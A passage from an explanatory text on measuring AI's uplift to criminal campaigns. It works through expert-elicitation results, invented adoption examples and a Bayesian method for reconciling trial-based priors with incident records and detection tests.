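In seven of the nine scenarios, then-current models increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors and attempts, than about probabilities. This disagreement especially affects estimates of volume uplift, which depends entirely on such quantities. If AI could multiply the number of actors by 1 to 2 and attempts per actor by 1 to 3, volume uplift could be anywhere from 1 to 6.

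Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The simulated experts' estimates were less uncertain than the human experts' estimates, but not necessarily more accurate, because the simulated experts had no additional data on what attackers do. For now, the model is mainly useful for showing which factors most need measuring, including the number of attempts, which field data could help estimate.

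### When a trial and the records disagree

Suppose that, according to trials and interviews, AI triples the number of campaigns an actor can run, and 20% of actors adopt it. If adopters were as active as everyone else beforehand and nobody else changes, the predicted uplift ratio is

U = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

All the numbers in this example are invented. The prediction also depends on who adopts AI. If adopters had already been twice as active as the others, they would have run a third of all campaigns, and U would be 1.67. Low adoption also reduces AI's overall effect. Even if Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 applied directly to the number of campaigns, 20% adoption would give a U of only 1.08.

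Suppose the number of recorded campaigns fell to 0.7 times its earlier level. If the number of campaigns would otherwise have stayed the same, this ratio equals U multiplied by the factor by which the detection probability, p, changed. For both the predicted U of 1.4 and the records to be right, p must have halved (0.7/1.4 = 0.5), for example from 40% to 20%. But the records fit other combinations equally well, such as a U of 1 and a 30% fall in p.

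A Bayesian model can weigh these possibilities. It starts with a prior, which is a range of plausible values for each unknown, and then gives more weight to combinations of values that fit the data. The prior for U could be centred on 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.8 to allow for doubts about the trial and adoption.

Planting similar test cases before and after AI became available could provide direct evidence on detection. Suppose these tests suggest that p fell to 0.8 times its earlier level, with a 95% range of 0.64 to 1. If we treat the recorded ratio of 0.7 as exact for simplicity, this implies a U of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. The model then takes a weighted average of the logarithms of 0.875 and the prior's estimate of 1.4, using logarithms because both are ratios. Each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the range's width on the logarithmic scale. The range from the detection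 tests is about a third as wide as the prior's, so the tests get almost ten times as much weight. The combined estimate of U is 0.91, with a range of 0.74 to 1.13.

With only a few test cases, the range for the change in detection might run from 0.2 to 3.2. That is twice as wide as the prior's range, so it would count only a quarter as much. The combined estimate would be 1.27, with a range of 0.69 to 2.37, even though the records and the best guess about detection are the same as before. The next table shows how the combined estimate depends on the centre of the prior.

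| Centre of the prior for U | Estimate of U with good evidence on detection | Estimate of U with thin evidence on detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1.4 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 2.34 |

Analysts with very different priors will reach similar conclusions if the evidence is good, but if it is thin, their conclusions will mostly reflect those priors. Collecting more incident reports would not help, because it would only make the 0.7 figure more precise. Analysts should therefore publish results for several priors, so that readers can see how much the conclusions depend on the data.

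Without any evidence on detection, the model would return the prior's 1.4 and an estimate that detection had halved. Citing that estimate as support for the trial would be circular, because it came from the trial.

A combined estimate can also be precise when its inputs contradict each other. Suppose good tests showed that detection had doubled, with a range of 1.6 to 2.5. The records would then imply a U of 0.35, and combining this with the prior of 1.4 would give 0.40, with a range of 0.32 to 0.49. That entire range lies outside what the trial and the adoption figures had made plausible. Before treating the result as strong evidence that AI reduced crime, analysts should check whether the planted cases were easier to detect than real ones, whether fewer criminals had adopted AI than they assumed, and whether crime was already falling for some other reason.
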